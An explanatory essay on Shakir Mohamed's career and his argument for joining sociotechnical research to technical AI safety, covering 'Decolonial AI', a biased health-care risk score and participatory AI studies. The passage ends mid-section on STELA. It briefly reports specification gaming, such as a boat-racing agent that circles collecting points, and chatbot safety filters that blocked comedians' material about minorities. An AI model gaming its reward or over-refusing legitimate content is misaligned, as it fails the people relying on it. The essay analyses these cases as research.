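# Shakir Mohamed on sociotechnical research and technical AI safety

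## Who Shakir Mohamed is and what the disagreement is about

Shakir Mohamed is a South African machine learning researcher and a research director at Google DeepMind. He became known for his work on generative models, programs that learn patterns in data and use them to produce new examples, and later worked on AI for weather forecasting. Since at least 2018 he has also written and spoken about how AI affects societies and who gets a say in it. His central claim is that researchers should study a technology together with the people and institutions around it, and he extends that claim to AI safety research.

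Many safety researchers, by contrast, look for faults in AI systems, try to repair them, and leave the institutions to others. It is not clear that this approach conflicts with Mohamed's, partly because he does not seem to have published any essay against technical safety research. He states his position explicitly in a few passages and shows it in his choice of research.

### Career

Mohamed comes from Lenasia, a township south of Johannesburg, and began an engineering degree at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in 2002. In an October interview for Wits University's *Wits and the making of an AI global leader* (2026), he credits the degree with teaching him to take a problem that "might otherwise paralyse you" and cut it down to something he could work on. In *Machine Learning with Social Purpose*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Mohamed (2023)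 similarly presented sociotechnical research as a way to make "the seeming vastness of social considerations" manageable for engineers.

According to his website, Mohamed did a master's degree at Wits on classifying proteins, then a PhD at Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani. His PhD was on Bayesian matrix factorisation, which explains a large table of data by a few hidden factors and tracks how uncertain each factor is. He then spent two years at the University of British Columbia before joining DeepMind in 2013, when it was a small London start-up. Google bought it the next year. TIME's *Shakir Mohamed*, a profile for the magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI, credits him with some of the early research on generative models at DeepMind. Much of his technical work concerned variational inference, which replaces a probability distribution too complicated to compute with a simpler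 approximation.

Mohamed and his colleagues applied these methods to weather forecasting. They trained a generative model on British radar images to predict rain up to 90 minutes ahead, the period in which forecasters can still act on a warning of heavy rain. A standard score did not distinguish between the deep-learning methods, even though some produced visibly blurred maps. So the team added other measures and asked expert meteorologists, almost 90% of whom preferred the generative model to the alternatives. A second model, GraphCast, forecasts the whole atmosphere up to ten days ahead. According to figures Mohamed gave in 2023, it beat the most accurate operational system of its type on 90% of 1,380 targets and took 60 seconds to run on a single chip.

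Mohamed argues that people who live with a system should help judge it, across the whole field. The meteorologists' part in the rainfall study is a small example of this, but a fairly easy one, because professional forecasters know the subject and the developers had good reason to listen to them.

He still held his post in October 2026, when Wits University gave his title as Director of Research. This was after a change in the laboratory's leadership. In August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis was moving from chief executive to chairman and that the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start a company. Mohamed's own website is less current. It has a 2023 footer and lists several appointments with end dates in 2024 or 2025, including an honorary professorship at University College London and a seat on the oversight board of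 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI.

### The Deep Learning Indaba

In 2017 Mohamed co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, a charity that aims to strengthen machine learning across Africa. An indaba is a gathering to discuss a serious matter. The charity's main activity is an annual meeting with lectures, mentoring and research posters, and it also supports smaller national events under the name IndabaX. TIME counted 36 countries with such events in 2023. Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026) reports 47, with about 6,000 people attending. The 2025 annual meeting, in Kigali, drew 988 people in person, 390 of them on travel grants. People who met at earlier Indabas founded Masakhane and Lelapa AI, which build language software for African languages.

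Mohamed treats the Indaba as part of his argument. He told ICML that it put into practice his theory about community, which is that grassroots organisations can produce kinds of understanding and research that established centres do not. The evidence for this is suggestive so far. The Indaba acknowledges in its own report that it has kept good counts of its activities but has hardly measured their longer-term effects on careers and institutions, which it began to do only recently.

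He may no longer lead the board. He signed Deep Learning Indaba's *Impact Report 2024* (2025) as co-founder and chair, but Emily Muller signed the trustees' message in the next report, and in late 2026 Wits University described him only as a co-founder.

### What TIME and AAAI recognised

"My personal mission is to work on machine learning that has a social purpose," Mohamed told TIME. He said he wanted to work on projects that put local communities' needs first. As a warning, he cited forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, in Peru in the late 1990s. According to TIME, the fishing industry misread or ignored the forecasts, partly because the scientists did not know how to talk to fishermen.

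Mohamed told the story differently in his 2023 keynotes, where the fishing companies understood the forecast, expected a weak season and laid off workers sooner. The difference matters for his argument because better communication would solve the problem in TIME's version but would not help the workers in the keynote version. There, the forecast was good and the companies used it competently, and the harm came from who held the power to act on it.

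In December 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, announced that Mohamed had won its 2026 award for AI that benefits humanity, which carries a $25,000 prize. AAAI (2025) cited his work in "empowering communities worldwide to learn, contribute, debate, and shape how AI is used". It also listed technical achievements: predicting organ damage from hospital records, showing that AI could compete with the leading weather forecasts, and bringing the science of learning into educational AI. He received the award in Singapore on 22 January 2026, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2026 award winners* (2026).

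The previous winner was the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Robohub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee chose him for his foundations for "provably beneficial AI" and his leadership in creating the field of AI safety. So in successive years the society gave the same prize to a founder of technical safety research and to an advocate of studying AI and society together, apparently seeing no need to choose between them.

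### Technical safety, alignment and the sociotechnical approach

Technical AI safety is research on how to train and test AI systems, inspect their inner workings and monitor them in use, so that they behave as intended and don't cause serious harm. Alignment is the part of this research that tries to make a system's goals and behaviour match human intentions or values. A sociotechnical approach studies a technology together with the people and institutions that shape it or are affected by it.

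Suppose a health service installs a chatbot in rural clinics to advise nurses. A technical safety researcher might ask whether someone could trick it into recommending a lethal dose. An alignment researcher might ask whether rewarding answers that human raters liked had trained it to seek approval rather than give correct advice. Someone who takes a sociotechnical approach would ask who chose the chatbot, whether it works in the languages the patients speak, and whether the nurses could get it withdrawn. In a 2025 paper featured in the Deep Learning Indaba's report, Hussen and colleagues found that current language models supported only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

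A researcher can pursue safety through sociotechnical work, because safety is a goal and the sociotechnical approach is a method. Even the question about the lethal dose has a social side, since somebody has to decide which answers count as dangerous and what a nurse should do when the chatbot refuses. The disagreement is over whether work on the system alone could ever be enough and, if not, whether the remaining work belongs to safety research or to a neighboring field.

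A technical researcher can agree that the social questions are all important and still favour a division of labour, in which one group makes the chatbot reliable and another considers who buys it. To answer that researcher, Mohamed needs the stronger claim that the technical work itself goes wrong when researchers do it apart from the social work, for instance because they test for the wrong failures.

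### How the ethics and safety communities formed

The AI safety community began with people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence and doubted that such machines would share human aims. For years they were mostly philosophers and staff of small non-profits. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a wide audience, and in 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities, restated part of it as ordinary machine learning problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from covering up a mess instead of removing it. The AI ethics community started from systems already in use. Computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists met at workshops on fairness in machine learning from 2014 onwards, and audits of commercial products gave them evidence. In one audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini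 and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

The two communities disagree about priorities. Many safety researchers argue that losing control of a very capable system could be irreversible, so the methods for preventing it have to exist beforehand. Their critics in AI ethics reply that identifiable people are being harmed now, and that talk of catastrophe draws money and lawmakers' attention away from them while flattering AI companies by making their products sound powerful. This dispute rests on a disagreement about what causes harm. Safety researchers typically look for a flaw in the system or a malicious user, while ethics researchers are more likely to look at the incentives and inequalities of the institutions that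 build and deploy it, and so expect that a system without any technical fault can still do damage. Plenty of researchers hold parts of both views. Wits University's *Trust ís the technology* (2026) records that when Mohamed lectured in Johannesburg in September 2026, the university's deputy vice-chancellor, Lynn Morris, named safety, misinformation, employment and existential risk in a single sentence.

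### Where Mohamed's views are on record

Mohamed's writing on society and AI starts with short essays on his blog. *Human-centred AI* collects those from 2018 to 2020. In one from 2018, "Decolonising Artificial Intelligence", he opens by complaining that people believe AI is global when it is confined to a few places and groups. Two years later he and two co-authors developed the theme in a philosophy paper, "Decolonial AI". He also discussed how decolonising AI differs from ethical AI on a TWIML podcast, *Decolonizing AI with Shakir Mohamed*. In 2023 he gave several keynotes, including the one at ICML, *Responsibilities of the Pioneer* at Stanford, and *Elevating our Evaluations*, on technical and sociotechnical standards for assessing AI. He has also co-authored studies of public participation in AI and of fairness to queer people.

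These sources deserve different weights. The keynotes are the best evidence of what he thinks because they are his alone, but he wrote them to rally an audience and asserts more in them than he argues. "Decolonial AI" argues at length, but his views in it are hard to tell apart from his co-authors'. The other co-authored studies show which problems he considers worth the effort. Any opinion about alignment that a reader takes from them is an inference.

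Mohamed has made few explicit statements about safety itself. He told ICML that safety work is incomplete without the people it sets out to protect, and at Stanford he called for "more expansive views of safety and benefit". In both cases he was asking researchers to add something to safety work, not to stop it. In the ICML talk he also mentioned "extreme risk" as one of several ways to regard AI, without endorsing or dismissing the idea.

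His more recent statements do not settle the matter. The last talk text on his blog appears to be *Generative Science* (Mohamed, 2023), from December 2023, which is about AI in scientific discovery. iAfrikan's May 2024 podcast, *Shakir Mohamed On Pioneering AI In Africa And Beyond* (2024), covers the Indaba's early years and his path into research. The lecture and the interview at Wits followed in September and October 2026. None of these, as published or reported, addresses alignment directly.

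The Johannesburg lecture comes closest to the concerns of safety researchers. Mohamed said that Africa has no independent institution to test the AI systems in its schools, clinics and courts and report publicly whether they work. He proposed creating one, along with a national observatory to record where AI is in use and a public-interest laboratory, arguing that "you cannot evaluate what you cannot make". He added that he wanted the institution to be independent of companies like his employer precisely because he works for one. Safety researchers also commonly call for independent testing, so the two programmes overlap in practice here. Their purposes differ somewhat, because Mohamed's evaluators would first ask whether a system works under local conditions, and he wants the people it affects to be able to object and have the work changed.

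The October interview shows a similar overlap. The article mentions alarm about "human annihilation", but that phrase is the writer's. Mohamed said he was most worried by a sense of being on "a runaway train", with people convinced that they no longer had choices. Safety researchers also fear a loss of control, usually to AI systems. Mohamed was talking about people who give up control too early, and he wanted them to take back choices about their institutions, their values and the standards they hold one another to.

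## The case for joining social safety to technical safety

Mohamed's main argument about technical safety takes up one paragraph of *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), a long paper proposing that AI researchers use the history of colonialism to foresee whom their systems will harm. In that paragraph, they ask whose values technical safety serves and call for discussion of "social safety" alongside it. They give most of their reasons elsewhere in the paper.

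William Isaac was Mohamed's colleague at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png was at the University of Oxford. The three declare equal contributions and state that their views are personal and do not necessarily reflect their organisations' policies, so the paper is poor evidence of what DeepMind thought about safety in 2020.

### AI as artefact and institution

The paper treats AI both as a set of artefacts, such as trained models, and as the network of companies, governments and laboratories that decide what to build and where to use it. Safety tests normally examine the artefacts, but many of the harms the paper is concerned with come from the institutions.

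They trace those harms to coloniality, the patterns of power that colonial rule set up and that outlived it. They find three forms of it in AI. Algorithmic oppression is the use of automated systems to keep one social group below another. For example, hate speech detectors have classified Black and queer slang as toxic. Algorithmic exploitation happens when an industry profits unfairly from people who have little protection. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 before using them in richer countries, partly because Nigerian data protection law was weaker. Algorithmic dispossession happens when rules concentrate power or assets in a few hands. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows that, in the authors' account, did not represent those countries' interests.

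The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. In a companion essay for Boston Review, the same authors give the flagging of queer slang as an example of dispossession rather than oppression. This barely weakens their argument about safety, which requires only that some harms involve no malfunction. Better software would help the people whose slang the programs misread, but it would not have answered the objections to Cambridge Analytica's trial or to the G20 declaration.

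### The argument about safety

To align a system, researchers need some statement of what it should do. According to *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, an announcement from September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification is the task of stating what people want. It involves an ideal specification (the wish), a design specification (the objective that engineers write down) and a revealed specification (the system's behaviour). A specification problem is a mismatch between the wish and the behaviour, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold.

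In a passage that Analytics India Magazine quotes, the DeepMind team described the aim as a system that follows "the designer's true wishes". Mohamed and his co-authors use the same vocabulary but ask why the designer's wishes should be the standard. They never set out their argument in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. Alignment research compares what a system does with a specification of what people want from it.
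2. Somebody writes that specification, and it is usually somebody with more power than the people the system affects.
3. A system can therefore meet its specification and still harm people whose interests the specification leaves out.
4. So research that aims to prevent harm must ask whose values the specification represents and who had the authority to write it, as well as whether the system meets it.

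The authors do not define social safety, but they seem to use the phrase to mean protection from harms that arise through society and power. A system can cause these harms even when it works as its designers intended.

They cite a colleague, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, on the question of whose values count. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates the technical part of alignment, how to encode values in a system, from the normative part, what values to encode. He argues that the task is to find principles that reasonable people could all accept as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and program it in, because reasonable people would still disagree with it. One option is to build on what many cultures already endorse, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Gabriel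 thinks a strong version of this would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before it could count as aligned. He also considers voting and other ways of adding up individual views.

Gabriel, in turn, cites *Decolonial AI* when he warns that encoding a single moral doctrine in powerful technology could lead to domination. Mohamed and his co-authors add to Gabriel's account a suspicion of the procedure for choosing principles. A fair procedure needs participants, and the paper notes that Africa, Latin America and Central Asia have had little part in writing AI ethics guidelines. Gabriel accepts this evidence and concludes that talk of a global consensus may be premature.

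Technical researchers have had some excuse for passing over the question of whose values a system follows. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that most technical discussion imagines one person giving instructions to one agent. That person both sets the goal and lives with the result, so the question hardly matters. It matters a great deal when a hospital buys software to sort its patients, because the patients live with the result but don't set the goal.

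### The Asilomar principles

The authors argue that an earlier generation of guidelines missed this. Their example is the 23 Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, coordinated around a 2017 conference. In their view, the principles concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

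They call both "critical issues" but object that the drafters ignored the conflict zones in developing countries where people feel new threats to peace first. They also say the drafters did not distinguish social from technical safety, or ask whose values the principles represented and how unequal societies would share the benefits and risks.

The text supports only part of this criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include one principle on autonomous weapons and five on longer-term issues. The drafters did ask what set of values AI should align with. They endorsed cultural diversity and shared prosperity, and they wanted superintelligence to serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation. But the criticism is right that they did not say who would decide what "human values" are, or what should happen when people disagree about them. Their value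 alignment principle also applies only to "highly autonomous" systems, which would leave out much of the software that was already making decisions about people in 2017.

### A health-care algorithm that hit its target

The main example is software that American health systems used to find patients for a scheme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. It used the program's inputs and predictions and records of what later happened to the patients, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

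The program gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the scheme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

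The developers had kept race out of the inputs. The bias came from having the program predict each patient's medical spending in the following year as a stand-in for medical need. On average, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to barriers that keep poorer patients from care, and to discrimination and mistrust between Black patients and the health system. An accurate forecast of spending therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

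The researchers' test for bias makes the difficulty precise. Let R be the risk score and Y the outcome of interest. The score is unbiased if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The program roughly passes if Y is spending, but fails badly if Y is illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The right choice of Y depends on what the scheme is for, so the tester can't determine it from data alone.

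This partly answers the researcher who would make the system reliable and leave the social questions to others. A team that thoroughly tested this program's scores against patients' spending would have reported almost no racial bias. Its technical work would have been wrong because nobody on the team knew or thought about how Black patients get medical care. The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

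Mohamed and his co-authors blame the values of the buyers, who cared more about lowering costs than about inequality. But they wrongly state that the algorithm led to African-American patients being rejected at a higher rate than White patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital sample and 19.2% of those enrolled, so they were accepted at a higher rate. The unfairness appears only when equally sick patients are compared, so an auditor who looked only at acceptance rates would have missed it.

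### Whether technical safety already covers this

A technical researcher could reply that this is an ordinary specification problem. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the written objective was to predict spending, which did not match need. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats specification as one of the field's three basic categories. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the Obermeyer study among real cases of value misalignment. Gabriel warns that a system will probably optimise some proxy for what people care about, and that even a nearly correct proxy can lead to disaster.

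The repair was also technical. When the researchers trained two new programs in the same way, one on spending and the other on chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the first and 26.7% in the second. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and the new target cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

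Statisticians now call this fault label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the case to study which patient information such programs should include. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* describes a method for finding label bias that needed records from only 1,024 patients.

The reply seems right that the case belongs to technical safety, which already had a category for the problem. But that doesn't show that technical researchers would have found the problem by themselves, because they had no reliable way to notice it. The detection method selected from three outcomes that people had already listed: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. Somebody first had to suspect that spending was a bad measure of need, and knowing how American medicine treats Black patients helped.

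If the health systems had simply wanted to save money, the case would not have been a specification problem. Their aim, the written objective and the program's behaviour would all have matched, and sick Black patients would still have missed out. Obermeyer and colleagues say that cutting costs was part of the scheme's purpose, so the real case lies somewhere between this version and one in which cost was only a bad proxy. The claim that a system can meet its specification and still do harm depends on the money-saving version. Mohamed and his co-authors would have had a stronger argument if they had separated that version from the problem of a bad proxy.

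Their argument has a limit, because choosing values fairly does not make a system adopt them. Patients, nurses and hospital managers could all agree that the scheme should serve the sickest, and a learning system could still find a shortcut that scores well and helps nobody. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It circled collecting points and never finished the race, even though nobody disagreed about the game's purpose. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) argues that the real cause of alignment problems is asymmetric information, where one party knows things that the other cannot check. Wider consultation about goals would not remove that asymmetry. Mohamed and his co-authors do not suggest otherwise, and they end their paper by calling for new technical research on value alignment and on interpretability,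 the study of how models arrive at their outputs.

Gabriel gives another reason to do the technical and social work together. He argues that the method used to build a system may restrict the values it can hold. He therefore doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people like later. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral theories that maximise a total, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how to make such an agent reliably respect rights. If he is right, a team that chooses its method before considering values has already partly decided which values the system can hold. His example may apply less to models that can take in moral principles as written text.

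### What colonial history adds

The argument so far does not depend on colonialism. Someone could accept all of it while believing only that powerful people write specifications and neglect others. The authors also maintain that discussions of power in AI are incomplete if they leave out colonial continuities.

Some of their cases don't support so strong a claim. Weak data protection law is enough to explain why Cambridge Analytica went to Nigeria. Colonial history may explain why the law was weak. They cite research that ties present-day inequality to colonial rule, but they don't trace the connection for Nigeria. Under the same heading, they include a trial of predictive policing in New Orleans by the data company Palantir, which went ahead without public approval. The New Orleans case suggests that companies test on people who cannot easily object, wherever those people live.

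Knowing the history would have helped more in the health-care case. Obermeyer and colleagues mention that Black Americans trust the health system less, and that some studies trace this to the revelations about Tuskegee, where government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A developer who knew about Tuskegee would have had a reason to distrust the spending data before training a model on it. In a comment for *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) make a related point about statistical models of cause and effect. A model of health need has to account for access to care even where nobody has measured it, and modellers need help from social scientists to know that such a variable is missing. The relevant history is mainly that of American racism, which Mohamed and his co-authors count as part of colonial history, but a reader could also know it without decolonial theory.

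Colonial history may also affect what people count as knowledge. The University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) presents the colonial dismissal of African beliefs about spirits as a way to discredit local resistance. If colonial rule narrowed the range of respectable ideas, a specification could omit some people's values even when those people help write it, because there is no accepted way to write those values down. Gabriel discusses a possible example, Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies in which a person is a person through other people. It is not obvious how to turn that idea into a reward for an agent serving one user. An account of inequality that looked only at who gets what would miss this problem, so the decolonial theory does seem to add something here.

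It remains unclear what anyone should build as a result. Png was unsure whether decolonial AI would mean putting a non-Western idea of fairness into an algorithm, according to Engadget's *DeepMind and Oxford University researchers on how to 'decolonize' AI*. She thought it more urgent to decolonise the world that already exists.

Mohamed and his co-authors state several limits of decolonial theory. It divides the world into centres of power and their peripheries, and they warn that careless use of this division reduces real lives to "the West and the rest". They also warn against grand historical narratives and against speaking for the oppressed. They therefore want researchers to combine the theory with other critical work, including economic analysis and studies of race, gender and law.

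### Critical technical practice

Critical technical practice is the remedy that bears most directly on safety. Mohamed and his co-authors take it from a 1997 essay by Philip Agre, an AI researcher who turned to studying the field's assumptions. People who build a system should keep questioning what they have taken for granted while they build it. Mohamed and his co-authors contrast this with impact assessments that researchers carry out as a secondary task. They apply the practice to safety, fairness, diversity, policy, and the use of AI to expose injustice.

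They give no procedure for safety researchers, but the health-care case suggests what one might involve. Before training the program, its developers would have asked which patients see a doctor less often than they need to. They could then have compared spending with blood tests and diagnoses for each group, and talked to patients the scheme had passed over. All of these steps were possible with the technology of the time.

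The paper has influenced later work, including *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024), and drawn some friendly criticism. Royer (2020), in *Research summary*, a review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, wrote that concrete ways for marginalised groups to influence decisions still had to be found, and that developers would need the theory in plainer language. The authors do not seem to have replied to her, but their *Boston Review* essay partly addresses both complaints. It is much easier to read, and in it they concede that "consciousness raising alone is insufficient". They ask for participation by affected communities, public documentation of AI systems, outside audits, and more money for sociotechnical research as systems become more capable.

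The Data Ethics Club, a discussion group made up largely of academics and data scientists, raised a harder problem when it read the paper in 2024. Members liked the proposals and wanted to try them, but doubted that they had the time or the influence (Woodgate 2024, *Decolonial AI*), since academics who stop to reflect fall behind less scrupulous rivals, and a product manager may be in charge of a single button. The group concluded that some regulation from above was necessary. The developers of the health-care program were in a similar position. They could have questioned the use of spending data, but they were selling to an industry that judged such programs by how well they predicted costs.

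## Including the people AI is meant to keep safe

The makers of the health-care program could reduce its bias by giving it something better to predict. In his ICML keynote, Mohamed (2023) described forecasts that did harm even though they needed no such correction. Scientists had improved rainfall forecasts in north-eastern Brazil and Zimbabwe to help poor farmers. Bank managers used the forecasts to protect their banks by denying credit to farmers who would otherwise have received it. Mohamed discussed this alongside the layoffs in Peru's fishing industry.

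Mohamed does not explain how the banks' use of the forecasts hurt farmers, but the mechanism is easy to reconstruct. Suppose drought ruins the harvest one year in five and nobody can predict which. A bank that lends every year has to charge enough interest in the good years to cover its losses in the bad one. A bank with a reliable forecast can stop lending before a drought. The more accurate the forecast, the less credit farmers can get in dry years, so improving the model would make this problem worse.

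It is less clear that the farmers lost overall. A farmer who is refused a loan before a drought also avoids a debt that the harvest could not have repaid, and competition between banks might lower interest rates in other years. Mohamed gives no figures and does not name the studies behind his cases. He also generalises too far when he describes a pattern in which "better models lead to greater harm and vulnerability". In his Stanford keynote, he pointed out that three-day forecasts of a hurricane's path are now more accurate than one-day forecasts were 40 years ago, and that the warnings make people safer.

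Still, these cases add to the health-care example, in which a bad proxy explained at least part of the harm. The forecasts in these cases were good, so someone testing the forecasting model alone would have found nothing to repair.

### The sociotechnical stack

A technical researcher could reply that the farmers' problem belongs to banking regulation, not machine learning. Mohamed answers with a model he calls the sociotechnical stack, after the "full stack" of software engineering. The model, which he offered as a first draft, has four layers at which people can act on AI.

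The slides for the talk name the layers and give examples of each. In the research and innovation layer, a team can document its model's limitations. Deployment and commercialisation includes outside audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Governance and accountability covers technical standards, certification and the rights of workers who label data. The last layer, community and cooperation, includes unions, protection for whistleblowers and citizens' juries, which are small panels of the public who hear evidence and deliberate.

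The stack therefore already includes much of technical safety. Mohamed lists red teaming and bug bounties under deployment, and safety evaluation under governance. He wants researchers to see these as parts of a larger system and to intervene wherever they can do the most good.

In the farmers' case, that would probably be governance. Forecasters could publish their error rates, and farmers' associations could advise on what to predict, but neither would bind the bank. A government could guarantee loans in drought years. Farmers might have warned the forecasters what the banks would do, but somebody with authority over the banks would still have had to act. So the forecasting cases support the stack better than they support public involvement in design, the part Mohamed cares about most.

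Mohamed made his main remark about safety while describing the community layer. After mentioning citizens' juries and co-design, he said that "our work in AI safety is incomplete without the inclusion of the people" it is meant to protect. He may have meant that people are entitled to a say in what protects them, or that researchers working without them will overlook dangers. He did not say which, and only the second claim can be tested.

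In the same passage he spoke of "wider social safeties, like organising, unionising, and grassroots community-building". This is the closest he comes to defining social safety, and it suggests protection that people get from their own organisations. On one slide, Mohamed also called for new forms of "social safety and care" tied to broad impact assessments and to release strategies. The matching list in the text of the talk omits this line. If he meant that impact assessments should affect whether and how a company releases a model, the proposal is close to what many safety researchers want from dangerous-capability tests.

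### What counts as participation

Mohamed defines participation as including people in the design of methods, being comfortable with disagreement, and being open to changing both what researchers work on and how they work on it. He adds that using raters or annotators to evaluate a method, or to supply better preference data, "is not a form of participation".

This excludes the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question. Developers train a second model to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and use its scores to adjust the chatbot. The raters influence how the chatbot behaves, but they normally apply criteria that somebody else chose. *Desired behaviors*, a review of how machine learning researchers approach ethics, finds a provisional consensus on three such criteria: helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Researchers at Anthropic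 had justified the choice partly by calling the three "simple and memorable". A rater who thought that the criteria were wrong, or that the product should not exist, could not say so through the ratings.

Mohamed has not always excluded data labelling from participation. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), a review on which he was the last of seven authors, counts data labelling by communities as participation. It sorts participatory projects by their purpose. Some use people to improve an algorithm's performance, for example by labelling data. Others consult people through surveys or focus groups to improve the design process, while the organisers keep control of the agenda. In the third kind, which the review calls collective exploration, a community decides what the project is for and can abandon it. The review describes this third kind as rare in AI and the first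 as potentially extractive, so the later definition mostly stops using the word "participation" for a practice that Mohamed and his co-authors already distrusted.

The ICML talk has its own inconsistency. Mohamed credits "expert participation" for the finding that meteorologists preferred his team's rainfall model, although the meteorologists' main task was to judge the model's forecasts. In his AISTATS talk, he also treated participation as part of evaluation, alongside fairness and social impact. A more consistent rule might be to count evaluators as participants when their judgement can change the project. Whether the meteorologists would count depends on what the team did with their criticisms.

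Two projects in the review show what stronger participation looks like. Masakhane, the African language network, had more than 400 participants from over 20 countries, who moved freely between roles, voted on meeting agendas and produced 46 benchmarks for machine translation. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, because they wanted people with a connection to the language to build its tools. Birhane and colleagues count refusal as a form of participation. That follows from Mohamed's requirement that a project be open to change, but it is a demanding condition for a company with a product to release.

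### What participants have added

Sometimes developers need outside help because their data cannot show whom a system is failing. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which Mohamed co-wrote, examines this problem for queer people in seven areas, including privacy, health and employment. A standard fairness test compares a system's error rates between groups, which requires a record of who belongs to which group. Sexual orientation and gender identity are often missing from the data. In some countries recording them would be dangerous, and some people's identities do not fit fixed categories. Training a program to guess them could expose people without their consent.

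One technical response is to protect every sufficiently large group without knowing which groups matter. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, or error. The alternative chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the loss of whichever possible group G fares worst:

min over θ of [ max over G of E(loss | G) ]

Tomasev and colleagues think such methods are promising, but they also want queer people to help develop AI systems. They cite a toxicity detector that rated drag queens about as offensive online as white supremacists, and suggest that queer colleagues might have prevented such errors. This is plausible, but the paper is a literature review and does not test it. In the keynote, Mohamed said the authors used their identities as queer researchers, and that their one clear conclusion was that the most vulnerable communities should help address such problems.

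His main example at Stanford was Dramatron, a program that helps writers draft plays and screenplays. It expands a one- or two-sentence summary into characters, a plot and dialogue, and the writer can edit or regenerate the text at each step. For *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (2022), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues paid 15 theatre and film professionals to write with the program in two-hour sessions. Mohamed did not work on the study. The team changed the program between sessions in response to complaints. For instance, they let writers review each scene before the program generated the next, and rewrote an instruction to avoid plagiarised titles.

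Several writers also complained of sexism. One observed that the leading characters were men and all the supporting characters women. None of the published changes was aimed at this. Participants had real influence over Dramatron's instructions, which the team could alter in an afternoon, but the sexism presumably came from the underlying language model, which the team used as it was.

A later study that Mohamed co-authored, *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024), bears more directly on safety. In three-hour workshops, 20 comedians who already used AI wrote material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard and then discussed the experience in focus groups. They rated the tools' creative support at 54.6 on average, on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 excellent. They also reported that the safety filters meant to prevent offensive output erased minority groups and their perspectives,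 for example by blocking material about some of them.

This is some of the best evidence for Mohamed's stronger claim, that technical safety work goes wrong when researchers do it separately from work on social questions. When a filter blocks a joke about a minority, its developers may think it worked, while a comedian from that minority sees censorship. But the study records opinions and does not measure how often the filters made this mistake. The researchers had also predicted complaints about censorship and asked about moderation in the focus groups, and they acknowledge that their questions may have influenced the answers.

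### STELA

The study closest to alignment research is *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), which describes a process for drawing up rules for chatbots with the help of people developers seldom consult. Mohamed is listed fourth of six authors, so the paper is better evidence of work he supported than of work he designed.

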